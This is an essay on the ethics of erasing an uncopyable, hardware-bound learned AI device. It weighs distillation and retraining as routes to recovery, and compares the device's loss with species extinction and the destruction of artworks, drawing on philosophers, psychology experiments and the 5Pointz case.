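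If hidden traits passed only between systems with the same starting point, distillation could rarely pass them from one analog chip to another, since no two chips start out alike. Later work makes it less clear when such traits pass. Nief and colleagues think the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model without changing its original weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on context. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, one student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

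Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect even when they trained all the weights of a small model, and also between models with different starting points. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group taught by a teacher without the preference. When student and teacher came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two models had different random starts and had seen their training text in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. So the effect doesn't require a shared start, but it was rare and usually tiny without one.

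The gap largely closed when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Every student then preferred the teacher's animal more than its comparison student did, and those from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with small language models and with preferences for animals, trees and colours, so the result may not carry over to a fault-spotting circuit. Still, it gives the laboratory good reason to record the device's raw output voltages as well as its warnings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, which is a reason to record responses to many kinds of input.

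Even a mark of the hardware can survive distillation. Small manufacturing differences give each chip a signature that is hard to forge. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports deliberately adding such a signature to a teacher's outputs and later recovering it from students of a different design. A laboratory could use this to prove that a student learned from its old device, but the student would still not be the device that spent three years in the laboratory.

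### Training again from the beginning

The laboratory could also train a new chip on the archived readings in their original order. With an ordinary digital network, the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and exactly the same arithmetic produce the same final weights. A new analog chip can't repeat the original's training this way, because each chip's defects are part of its starting point.

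Recovering a network's behaviour doesn't require recovering its exact weights. In a digital network, two units in a layer can be swapped, along with their connections, without changing any output. A layer of 10 units therefore has 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. A retrained network could match the original perfectly and still have weights that look unrelated to the original's.

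It is harder to say whether a retrained model would organise its knowledge in a similar way. Tang and colleagues' results give an indirect measure, since hidden traits seem to pass more easily between networks that are alike inside. The trait they tested, a preference for bears, passed in 16% of runs between models that saw the same text in the same order but started from different random weights. It passed in 47% between models that started from the same weights but saw the text in a different order. Both figures are well below the 97% for a single model, which suggests that the starting weights and the order of the text each have a lasting effect. The small models also became able to pass on traits at different stages of training, even when they had the same size and design. But a preference for bears is a narrow test, and two networks that fail to pass it on may still have learned much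 the same things about language.

Retraining also depends on accurate records. Tang and colleagues found that some published models, supposedly trained from different random starts, had all used the same one, so they had to train new models themselves.

A skill is easier to recover than the circuit that had it. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* repeated Thompson's experiment on a modern chip of a different make and evolved another tone discriminator, without needing Thompson's chip or his final settings.

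### Four grades of recovery

Recovery is therefore a matter of degree, and the grades below run from the easiest to the hardest.

| Grade | What counts as recovering it | How far the methods get |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A system gives the same outputs for the same inputs | Imitation and retraining can come close, at least on the inputs that engineers test |
| Internal organisation | A system reaches those outputs in the same way | Imitation passes on some hidden traits, and retraining may produce a different organisation |
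| Exact state | The same charges work together with the same defects | Engineers might come close on the original chip, but not on another |
| History | The system that went through the three years of training still exists | None of the methods can supply this |

Welfarists care mainly about the device's behaviour, because the staff need its warnings about their instruments. They care about its internal organisation if a researcher wants to know how it compensated for its defects, and about its history only for the sake of someone like the technician.

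Dworkin's account also gives some weight to behaviour. If an engineer taught the device with great skill and a student now does what she taught the device to do, her work is still producing results, so clearing the device wastes less of it. The more of her work went into how the circuit solves the problem, the more its internal organisation matters too.

The exact state is very hard to recover, but it matters least. It has some importance on Floridi's view, because he treats a thing's data as part of what it is, though the device loses its exact state every day as it learns. A scientist might need the exact state to check a published claim about particular transistors, but a close approximation is enough for most other purposes.

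Bradford's account depends on history, and a rebuild on another chip would not share the original's history. The drained lake is a harder case, because the lake indirectly shapes a student trained on the device's outputs. Bradford does not say how direct the connection has to be, and a student that learns only the device's warnings preserves much less of the lake than the original charges did.

Cohen's principle raises a different problem if the laboratory clears a valuable device and later writes the old charges back into the same chip. If the restored system is the same valuable thing, the laboratory only interrupted it. If it is a new thing exactly like the old one, the owner had a reason to regret clearing the chip, even though no test could tell the two apart.

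## Comparison with the extinction of a species

A laboratory that trains a new AI system on an old one's outputs preserves a skill after the old system is gone. Plants and animals do something similar when they reproduce, and people usually mind the end of a lineage much more than the death of one of its members. Suppose one bulldozer crushes the last 50 plants of a rare shrub, and another crushes 50 plants of a shrub that grows by the million. Most people would say that losing the rare shrub is far worse, even though shrubs feel nothing and the same number die in each case. *The ethics of species extinctions* (Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023) quotes the conservation biologists Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox: "Death is one thing; an end to birth is something else."

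One explanation appeals only to what future people would lose. Seedlings will soon replace 50 common shrubs, but once the rare species is gone, nobody can study it or make a medicine from it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that only individuals with interests can have rights, so the duty to protect endangered species is really a duty to future human beings. A welfarist can agree, and can also count as a loss the good lives that animals of an extinct species would have led.

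This explanation gives little reason to save a species that nobody will ever want. Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, gives the example of the tidal shore beggar's-tick, an endangered member of a group of nuisance weeds with clinging seeds. It differs little from its common relatives and is unlikely ever to be useful. Rolston grants that its extinction might be good riddance as far as people are concerned, but he thinks they should save it anyway.

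### Rolston on the worth of a lineage

Rolston, an environmental philosopher, argues in roughly these steps:

1. Each organism is a token of a type. It inherits a form of life, keeps it going for a while and passes it on.
2. The type is a real lineage that has adapted to its surroundings over a very long time, and taxonomists discover it rather than invent it.
3. Such a lineage is good in itself, whether or not it is useful to people.
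4. When one organism dies, the lineage carries on. When a species dies out, the lineage ends, along with everything that might have descended from it.
5. So people who cause an extinction destroy something of value besides the organisms, and they have a duty not to do it.

Rolston calls the extinction of a species "superkilling". One of his examples is *Rhododendron chapmanii*, an endangered plant of the south-eastern United States. When one plant dies, another replaces it, and the species needs this turnover to adapt to a changing climate. It can no longer adapt once the last plant has died.

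Not everyone agrees that species are real in this way. Botanists are divided over whether two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, belong to the same species, and Darwin thought naturalists used the word "species" for convenience. If a species is only a label, it is hard to see how anyone could owe it protection. Rolston replies that species, like mountains, exist even though their edges are vague. Members of a species usually share ancestry, anatomy and genes and can interbreed, and he takes the agreement between these tests as evidence that the lineage exists.

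The claim that lineages are good in themselves is more contentious. Rolston supports it by pointing to evolution's achievement in producing several million species from none. This resembles Dworkin's idea that nature invests creative work in species, but Dworkin was describing people's convictions, whereas Rolston thinks the value would exist even if nobody recognised it. A sceptic can find evolution astonishing and still deny that each of its products is good. Wienhues and colleagues describe the philosopher Ronald Sandler's more modest view that a species can have value because people prefer that it exist, or because valuing it follows from their deepest commitments. The beggar's-tick would have none of this value unless somebody cared about it.

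Rolston limits the duty to extinctions that people cause, because these, unlike natural extinctions, usually don't make room for new species. He compares the difference to that between natural death and murder. He also allows other considerations to override the duty when the species is a pest or a disease organism. He writes that species have "their own welfare", but he accepts that they aren't sentient and don't care what happens to them. So in the ordinary sense, a species has no more welfare than the laboratory device.

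### Russow on admiring tigers

Lilly-Marlene Russow argued in *Why Do Species Matter?* (1981) that people who look for value in the species itself are looking in the wrong place. Lecture slides from Manchester University list some of the cases she used. Laboratory rats suggest that a greater number of species is not what matters. Père David's deer, which survived only in captivity after dying out in the wild, suggests that an animal's ecological role may not matter either. Zebras suggest that a species' value may rest on some distinctive feature. Her own explanation runs as follows:

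1. Most people think the world would be poorer without bald eagles, much as it would be without the Grand Canyon or a great work of art. So the value seems to be aesthetic, in a loose sense.
2. What people admire is the grace and beauty of the tigers they encounter, and not of the species *Panthera tigris*.
3. So the value belongs to individual animals.
4. People have fewer chances to see members of a rare species, so they value each one more highly.
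5. Extinction is therefore bad because there will be no more individuals of that sort to admire.

In *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen raise two objections. First, the chance of seeing an animal cannot explain the special value that members of endangered species seem to have. Wolverines are not endangered, but they are so elusive that a hiker might be as unlikely to see one as to see a member of some endangered species. The endangered animal still seems to have a special value that the wolverine lacks. Second, they think that wholes can be beautiful. People admire a piece of music as well as its notes, and a flock of starlings as well as each bird. Nobody can see a whole species, but nobody can see the whole moon at once either, and it is still beautiful. They compare watching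 one of the last members of a species to hearing the last notes of a performance.

Beauty also fails to explain some conservation work. *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value* discusses the chub, a Colorado River fish that people have tried hard to save although it looks unimpressive and has no evident use. Russow could accept that losing the chub would matter little, but many conservationists could not.

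Her account is easier than Rolston's to apply to the laboratory device, because it places value in individuals and doesn't require a lineage. But it does require something to admire. An engineer might admire how elegantly the circuit has learned to offset its own defects, and so have an aesthetic reason to keep it. That reason would be weak if most trained circuits offset their defects just as elegantly.

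### Sober on rarity and art

Elliott Sober, who rejected the argument from ignorance, also saw that rarity is a problem for familiar moral theories. Wienhues and colleagues cite him on theories that are concerned only with individuals. The difficulty arises in this way:

1. Suppose that morality takes account only of how individual animals fare.
2. A whale from a species of 500 can suffer or flourish just as much as a similar whale from a species of 500,000.
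3. So the rarity of its species gives nobody a reason to save the rarer whale first.
4. Conservationists think there is such a reason, so they need a different theory of what matters.

The claim that every extinction makes the living world poorer does not help much, because each species might still matter only a little. According to the teaching notes *The Value of Biodiversity*, Sober considers this possibility. If so, a fairly modest benefit to people could outweigh the loss of one species.

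Sober's own proposal, according to the summary from Oxford University Press, compares environmentalism with aesthetics and leaves the ordinary concern for individual welfare in place:

1. People value artworks for more than the pleasure or use they get from them.
2. They can do so without thinking that a painting has interests.
3. Species and other natural things may be valuable in a similar way.
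4. So environmentalists can value a species for more than its usefulness without treating it as a being with interests.

Comparing species to artworks makes the value of species depend on an account of why artworks matter. In *The ethics of historic preservation* (2016), Matthes notes that philosophers have often used the preservation of art to explain the preservation of nature, while scholars of cultural heritage have borrowed arguments from environmental writers. He asks which should explain the other, or whether the value of the past explains both. If each side only borrows from the other, the comparison supports neither. Attfield separately objects to Sober's use of aesthetic value to avoid theories on which wholes matter. Odenbaugh and Tenen's examples also make that use doubtful, since a person who admires a flock is admiring a whole.

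A species also differs from a painting because it is a scattered population that keeps changing, while a painting is a single, finished object. The laboratory device is a single object, but it keeps changing as it learns.

### The last of its kind

A species normally has many members and a future, but the laboratory device is one individual without descendants, so it is most like an endling, the last living member of a species. In *Rarity and Endangerment*, Simon James considers a young male Javan rhino called Tukul and asks why the scarcity of other Javan rhinos would make him matter more.

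As long as there are fertile females, Tukul has what James calls progenitive value, because he could help preserve the species by breeding. This value usually rises as a species becomes rarer, but not always. Suppose there are 99 males and one female, and the female dies. The species is only slightly rarer, but every male has lost nearly all his progenitive value. James doubts that rarity increases the value a rhino has for its own sake, and suggests it may only draw attention to value already there. Rolston denies that rarity is valuable as such, since some diseases are rare.

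If Tukul becomes the last rhino, he loses his progenitive value but gains what James calls persistence value, because the species continues to exist as long as he does. If five rhinos survived, none would have persistence value, because any one could die without ending the species. James is unsure how much persistence value is worth. A few more years are very little compared with the millions the species took to evolve, though they might mean a lot to people who love rhinos. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the death of the last animal of a species is especially bad because no survivor shares its way of experiencing the world, a reason that cannot apply to a device that has no experiences.

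The device has something like progenitive value if engineers could use it to train a successor. But once they have recorded enough of its outputs, they can train the successor from the recordings, so keeping the device adds little. James similarly notes that one could treat a rhino's sperm or eggs, rather than the rhino, as what ultimately has progenitive value.

Persistence value also does little to show that the device's continued existence matters. Tukul's continued existence matters because the Javan rhino was already a valuable species before he was born. The device has no such predecessors, and a kind invented to fit it alone would still have to meet Martin's condition that the kind ought to have a member.

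### A family of systems trained alike

A group of related devices is a better match for a species than a single device is. Suppose a company runs 200 analog devices of one design. Each year it erases 20 of them and retrains them on the outputs of the best of the rest, as Hinton imagined older analog machines teaching younger ones. After 30 years, no device in use has learned directly from the first devices, and some of the skills passed down from device to device are not recorded in any manual.

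Clearing one of the 200 is then like the death of one rhododendron. The other 199 continue the family, and the blank chip gives it a new member. An animal's death is a less exact comparison, because it can deprive the animal of a life that was good for it, whereas the device has no welfare to lose. The family doesn't need any particular member, though one might still matter for another reason, as the device that learned from the drained lake might.

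Clearing all 200 at once would be more like an extinction, though how much more depends on the records. If the company kept the design and the original readings, it could start another family, which would probably develop somewhat differently. If the skills existed only in the devices, they would be permanently lost. Rolston thinks zoos preserve a collection of individuals but cut the species off from the habitat in which it evolves. By the same reasoning, storing the devices switched off would not fully preserve the family.

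The family would still lack the natural origin and long past that Rolston values in a species. The philosopher Robert Elliot considers natural origin especially important. *Historical Environmental Values* (Scoville 2013) discusses his example of a mining company that digs up a stretch of dunes and promises to restore it perfectly. Elliot thinks the restored dunes would generally be less valuable than the originals because natural processes did not produce them. If natural history were the only sort of history that counted, no family of machines could have any of this value.

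According to Scoville, other philosophers (John O'Neill, Alan Holland and Andrew Light) see no good reason to count only natural histories. Scoville's own example is the diversity of crops that farming communities have developed and maintained through their particular ways of using the land. A crop variety is probably a closer match for a family of trained devices than a wild species is, because people help to produce it and it may disappear if they stop looking after it. Communities may have good reason to keep such varieties, but much of that reason comes from the food the varieties provide and the people whose work and customs they embody.

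A family of devices can also be valued for its design, regardless of who made it. Wienhues and colleagues report Brendan Cline's view that what is worth saving in living organisms is their "irreplaceable design", which inspires awe at how well their structures work. Thompson's evolved tone detector had something of this quality, since nobody had planned how it worked. But engineers have since evolved another tone detector on a different chip, so it is hard to call the design irreplaceable, even if no second circuit would work in quite the same way.

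### Ranking what to save

Conservationists cannot save everything, and neither could a company with thousands of hardware-bound systems. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, offers a way to rank projects by how much they achieve for their cost. It treats conservation as Noah's problem of choosing which species to take when the ark is too small. The priority of each species is

R = (D + U) × ΔP ÷ C,

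where D is its distinctiveness, U is its direct value, ΔP is how much the project raises its chance of survival and C is the cost. Noah boards the species with the highest R and works down the list until the ark is full. According to Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), the rule is not exactly optimal but comes close.

One measure of a species' distinctiveness is how long ago it shared an ancestor with its nearest relative. Weitzman's earlier paper *What to Preserve* separates distinctiveness from other reasons to save a species. People who want to save the whooping crane because it is majestic are citing a direct benefit, which belongs in U. Weitzman defines diversity by how different the members of a collection are from one another.

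Suppose a laboratory has a fault detector much like several others (D = 1) that the staff find very useful (U = 5). It also has a system trained on glacier sounds, which is unlike anything else (D = 10) but less useful (U = 2). Maintaining either one costs one unit. Maintenance would raise the fault detector's chance of surviving the next decade from 40% to 90%, and the glacier system's from 30% to 50%.

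| | Distinctiveness + direct value | Gain in survival chance | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-spotter | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Glacier device | 10 + 2 = 12 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 |

The glacier device is worth twice as much but ranks lower because the money spent on maintenance raises its chance of survival by less. It would rank higher if the increase were more than 25 percentage points.

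A system's distinctiveness also depends on which others survive. *A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) measures the diversity of a set by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one member has. Suppose devices A and B can each detect leaks, which is worth 2, and overheating, which is worth 3, while device C can detect leaks and also vibration, which is worth 4. The set is worth 9. Clearing either A or B alone loses nothing, because the other has the same skills. Clearing both loses 3, because C can't detect overheating. An owner who judged each device separately could therefore clear both and lose something of value.

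Members of a collection may also depend on one another. *Conservation priorities when species interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) extends Weitzman's ranking to allow for this. If the staff use the glacier device to recalibrate the fault-spotter, preserving the glacier device might raise the fault-spotter's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. That adds 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 to the glacier device's priority, bringing it to 3.3, the highest on the list.

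None of these methods shows that distinctiveness is good for its own sake. Users make that judgment when they choose D, and they could use the formula to give a high score to a chip with random charges.

### What one more species is worth to drug companies

In the 1990s many people hoped that drug companies would pay to protect forests so they could search them for useful chemicals. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper limit on what one additional species could be worth to such research. The limit was modest even under favourable assumptions, and slightly different assumptions made it drastically lower. They estimated that land in the regions richest in threatened species was worth less than $21 a hectare for this research.

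If useful chemicals are common, species are redundant, and a company that loses one will probably find what it needs in another. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* explains that if useful chemicals are instead so rare that two species are unlikely to contain the same one, any given species is very unlikely to contain one at all.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a cure is worth $100 million, there are n species to test, and each has the same independent chance p of containing it. Ignoring the cost of testing, one more species matters only if it contains the cure and none of the others does, so it is worth

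p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × $100 million.

With 1,000 species, each with a 1% chance of yielding a new product, one more species is worth about $44. If the chance is one in 100,000, it is worth about $990. The value peaks at about $37,000, when the chance is one in 1,000. With a million species, the highest possible value is only about $37. Species as a whole could still be extremely valuable, just as water is essential to life although one more bucket of it is usually cheap. Resources for the Future adds that new products may not be the most important reason to preserve diversity.

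The economists Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that researchers don't test species at random. They use what they know about ecology and plant families to test the most promising species first. Because this saves time and money, a promising species can be worth a lot even when species are plentiful. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 species each have a 5% chance of containing the cure and the other 990 each have a one in 100,000 chance. Losing one of the ten would then cost about $3.1 million, and losing one of the others about $590.

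An owner with 1,000 stored devices and no record of what each one learned from has to treat them all alike, and each is probably worth very little to research. If labels show that ten of them learned from places that no longer exist, the owner has a good reason to keep those ten and can more easily justify clearing the rest.

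## Comparison with the destruction of an artwork

Sober compared species with artworks, but the laboratory device is a closer match for a painting, since both are single objects whose owners can quickly destroy what is special about them. Not every artwork is a single object, though. Burning a copy of *Middlemarch* does not damage the novel, but burning the *Mona Lisa* seems to destroy the work itself, however many good reproductions survive.

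### Works that a copy can and cannot replace

The usual terms for this difference come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968). He called a work autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine" (quoted in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's entry *autographic*). Painting is autographic, while music and literature are allographic, which means that any correct copy of a novel is as much the novel as any other.

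Goodman traced the difference to notation. A novel consists of letters, spaces and punctuation marks in a certain order, so anyone can check one copy against another, and the typeface doesn't matter. Painting has no such notation. In a passage that Meskin quotes in *ontology of the digital photograph*, Goodman says that we cannot dismiss any feature of a picture as incidental, so we have to identify the real painting by tracing it to the artist's hand. An autographic work can still have many genuine instances. Shusterman's *Goodman on the Work of Art* gives the example of prints, which are genuine if they come from the right plate.

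A weight file is like a text because it consists of only two characters, 0 and 1, and a computer can compare two copies bit by bit. A hardware-bound system is more like a painting, because nothing separates the features that matter from those that don't. Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, had no connection to its output, yet the circuit worked badly without them. Wiping one of a company's ten thousand copies of a model is therefore like burning one paperback copy of a novel, since the other copies remain, whereas clearing the laboratory device destroys the original, as burning a painting does.

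The match is weaker than it looks, because Goodman's test concerns what counts as genuine, while the device is unusual only in that engineers cannot copy it. A painting would still be autographic if a machine could copy it atom for atom, but the staff would use such a copy of the device because it would detect the same faults. The device may be closer, by Goodman's test, to a novel that survives in one manuscript that nobody can transcribe.

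People can also insist on an original even when copies are easy to make. Adler (2023) argues that the art market creates value through a "norm of authenticity", which she calls a "mutually agreed upon fiction". She argues that the same norm now governs the market for NFTs, which are tradable records linked to items such as digital images. Anyone can copy the image, but buyers pay for the one the market treats as authentic.

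Some philosophers doubt that originals are special even in painting. According to *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly*, Gregory Currie holds that a painting and its copy differ aesthetically only if somebody could perceive a difference between them. On his view, burning an original would cause no aesthetic loss if a perfect copy survived, though it might cause a historical loss.

### What it means to destroy a model

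If a novel or a model doesn't depend on any one copy, it is not obvious that anyone could destroy it at all. Saad considers an argument to this effect in *Model weight preservation*:

1. A model such as Claude Opus 4.6 consists largely of its weights, and weights are numbers.
2. Numbers are abstract objects, which exist whatever anybody does.
3. So nobody can destroy the model, and trying to preserve it makes as little sense as trying to preserve your favourite number.

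Saad mostly works with a different conception, on which a model is abstract but temporary and exists only while some hardware implements it. He compares it to the laws of a nation. On that conception, a company destroys the model by erasing the last copy. He raises the issue to ask whether stored weights could help a being with welfare survive, but the same question arises for a model without welfare.

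The first conception may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the model. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each is a string of 128 billion bits, and the number of possible strings of that length has about 38.5 billion digits. Once every copy is gone, the right string still exists in the sense that the number 7 does, but nobody will ever find it. People lose access to the model, just as they lose access to a symphony when the last score burns and nobody remembers the music.

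A type is therefore lost, in the sense that matters to people, when it has no tokens left and nobody can make another. A token is lost when the object breaks up or stops being the thing it was. A list of the device's charges is as indestructible as any other list of numbers, but the list is not the device. Clearing the device destroys a token of a type that nobody could run again.

### Authors and meanings

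A painting's history matters to most people because somebody made the painting and meant something by it. Jarrett (2012) recounts in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* that *The Disciples at Emmaus* was famous as a Vermeer until it turned out to be a forgery by Han van Meegeren. Its value then collapsed, although the canvas had not changed.

Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) argue in *The Mind in the Object* that two conditions explain why people value originals so highly. The object must have a symbolic meaning, and its maker must have controlled how that meaning took shape in this particular object. On this account, if a sculptor makes three different clay models and a machine carves one marble from each, people would accept all three marbles as the sculptor's own expression. If the machine carves all three from one model, people would value them less. In their six experiments,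 the effect appeared for symbolic objects but not for objects that people value for their function or looks.

The laboratory device meets neither condition. It is a tool, and nobody controlled what any particular charge became, because a fixed rule adjusted the charges in response to the readings. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* makes the related point that AI-generated pictures lose value in viewers' eyes because the chain from a human mind and body to the object is broken. In the device's case, there was never a message to convey.

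Photography is a possible counterexample, since light and chemistry put every grain of a photograph in place, and Meskin finds it plausible that ordinary photographs are autographic. But a photographer chooses the scene and the moment. If an artist took a blank chip to the lake before the developer drained it, trained the chip on the movement of the water for three years, and exhibited it as a portrait of the lake, the learned state would have an author and a meaning, and clearing it would destroy an artwork. A chip that a laboratory trained on the same water to predict floods might hold the same charges without being an artwork. The learned state is an artwork in the first case because of what the artist did and meant, so the comparison with art gives no reason to value the learning in itself.

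### Experiments with originals and duplicates

Psychologists have tested whether people treat artworks and tools differently. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which people read about an original and a duplicate and judged what they were worth. They tested two explanations for the preference for originals. One is performance, the idea that an original results from a creative act and a duplicate from copying. The other is contagion, the feeling that an artist's touch leaves something of the artist in the object.

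In one of two experiments Jarrett describes, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and half read that one artist had copied the other. The first group gave the paintings similar values, while the second valued the copy especially low and the earlier painting especially high. Everyone was told that only one of each painting existed, so rarity cannot explain the difference.

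In the other study, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture, either largely by hand or with machinery. They valued the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked by hand, and the effect was stronger if the sculptor made only one. Working by hand made far less difference to how they valued the furniture.

The gap between artworks and artifacts also appeared with duplicates. According to a blog post on a-n, a website for artists, Newman said in a talk that only the duplicate artwork was consistently worth less than its original. Newman and Bloom suggest that function and history compete for people's attention, so an object's past matters less to people when its usefulness matters more. If so, the laboratory's staff, who need warnings about faults, would be quite willing to exchange the device for a duplicate.

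Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a later study by Newman and others that is closer to the device's case, because the original is destroyed. In its first experiment, 37 undergraduates read about a student who made an artwork or a tool, which was duplicated and then destroyed. They were less likely to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool, but more likely to see a duplicate artwork that way if the artist had made it himself. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that people would see a rebuilt fault detector as a continuation of the old one.

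However, people can prefer an original even when it has no maker. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes perfect duplicates. Each person judged one object and its copy. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine an item's price, how much the person would like to own it and whether it belongs in a museum.

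| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Americans put a much larger premium than Indians on the original painting and the original sweater. The two groups hardly differed on the bone and the moon rock, which nobody made and which matter because they come from a distant time or place. A second experiment with 609 people gave much the same pattern. The device that learned from the drained lake is more like the moon rock than the painting, so many people would probably prefer it to a perfect copy even though it has no author.

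### From what people prefer to what is valuable

These experiments show which facts about an object's past affect people's judgments, but not whether those judgments are correct. The participants mostly estimated prices, and if Adler is right, prices in the art market rest on a convention. Someone who accepts Currie's view can agree with every result and still think people pay too much for originals.

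Explaining a preference can also cast doubt on it. If people prefer an original because they feel that the artist's essence has rubbed off on it, and there is no such essence, they seem to be mistaken. *The Vanity of Small Differences* replies that contagion effects are not clearly irrational, even if they are rooted in magical thinking. Currie, who spoke at the same event as Newman, found contagion too illogical an explanation and said that a work contains traces of how the artist worked and thought. Such traces would be a good reason to study an original closely. A scientist might have a similar reason to study the device's charges, but that reason would concern gaining knowledge.

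Marsh and Hick (2014), in *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art*, raise a different problem for contagion. Shakespeare handled his manuscripts as closely as Leonardo handled his panels, so contagion alone should make the manuscript of a play as special as a painting. Marsh and Hick told 32 people that the original of a famous work was gone but copies remained. Participants said the work still existed in 99% of answers about novels, plays, poems and music, but in only 58% of answers about a painting and a sculpture. So people do make something like Goodman's distinction, but more than half thought the *Mona Lisa* would still exist after the original was destroyed.

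A survey cannot settle whether its respondents are right. But many philosophers think that what a painting is depends on how people treat paintings, and Marsh and Hick point out that these philosophers must account for the respondents' answers or explain them away. No similar argument shows that a thing has final value because people think it does, unless value also depends on people's attitudes. A welfarist can use the results more directly, since people who prefer originals may be worse off if they lose them.

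*The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* (Matthes 2012) discusses a brain-imaging study in which people responded in a characteristic way to pictures they believed were authentic Rembrandts, whether or not the pictures were authentic. Matthes thinks authenticity should be where we start to evaluate a thing, not where we stop. A Vermeer forged by van Meegeren, for example, is an authentic van Meegeren. Likewise, the laboratory device is the authentic product of its three years, but we still have to ask whether that makes it valuable in a way that a replacement would not be.

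### 5Pointz and the Visual Artists Rights Act

American law sometimes stops people from destroying artworks they own. Under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, an artist can prevent the destruction of a work of "recognized stature", even after selling it. The Act covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs, but only if they exist in a single copy or a signed and numbered edition of up to 200. Novels and recordings have no such protection, so the law roughly follows Goodman's distinction.

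The best-known case under the Act concerned 5Pointz, a warehouse complex in Queens, New York. Its owner, Gerald Wolkoff, had let graffiti artists paint the walls for years, and it became famous. By 2011 he was planning to replace it with apartment blocks, and the artists sued in 2013, when he sought the city's approval. Judge Frederic Block refused to halt the project, and Wolkoff had the walls whitewashed overnight before Block published his reasons. The buildings stood for about ten more months, so the whitewashing destroyed only the art and left the physical object in place, as clearing a chip does.

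In 2018 Block awarded 21 artists $6.75 million, the maximum of $150,000 for each of 45 works. He wrote that he would not have found the destruction wilful if Wolkoff had waited for his demolition permits. An appeals court upheld the award in 2020. Wolkoff had argued that the artists always knew the buildings would come down, but the court held that even a temporary work can have recognised stature. A short life may be part of a work's appeal, but that does not entitle someone else to destroy it early.

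The Act protects the artist's interests. Only the artist can sue, so a neighbour who loved the murals could not have done so. The artist can give up the right in writing, and for works made since the Act took effect in 1991, the right ends when the artist dies. A collector who burned a van Gogh would not break the Act. Public opinion matters only in deciding whether a work is important enough to be protected from destruction. A welfarist could support all of this, because none of it depends on a painting mattering for its own sake.

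Other laws protect wider groups. California allows public-interest organisations to sue to preserve some artworks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* (2018) cites international agreements based on the idea that all of humanity has an interest in cultural property, and a proposal that preserving such objects should take priority over anyone's claim to own them. It also describes scholars who want to treat heritage as having intrinsic value, as many people treat nature, but even they would need a reason to count a trained chip as heritage.

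An engineer who sued to save the laboratory device under the 1990 Act would almost certainly lose. A fault detector is not among the kinds of work the Act lists, and the Act excludes what employees make as part of their jobs. Precedent would also be against the engineer. The artist Chapman Kelley planted a large wildflower garden in a Chicago park and sued when the park authority cut it back. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected his claim, partly because a garden keeps changing and nature, rather than the gardener, determines much of its form. The device's learned state also keeps changing, and the readings shaped it more than any engineer did.
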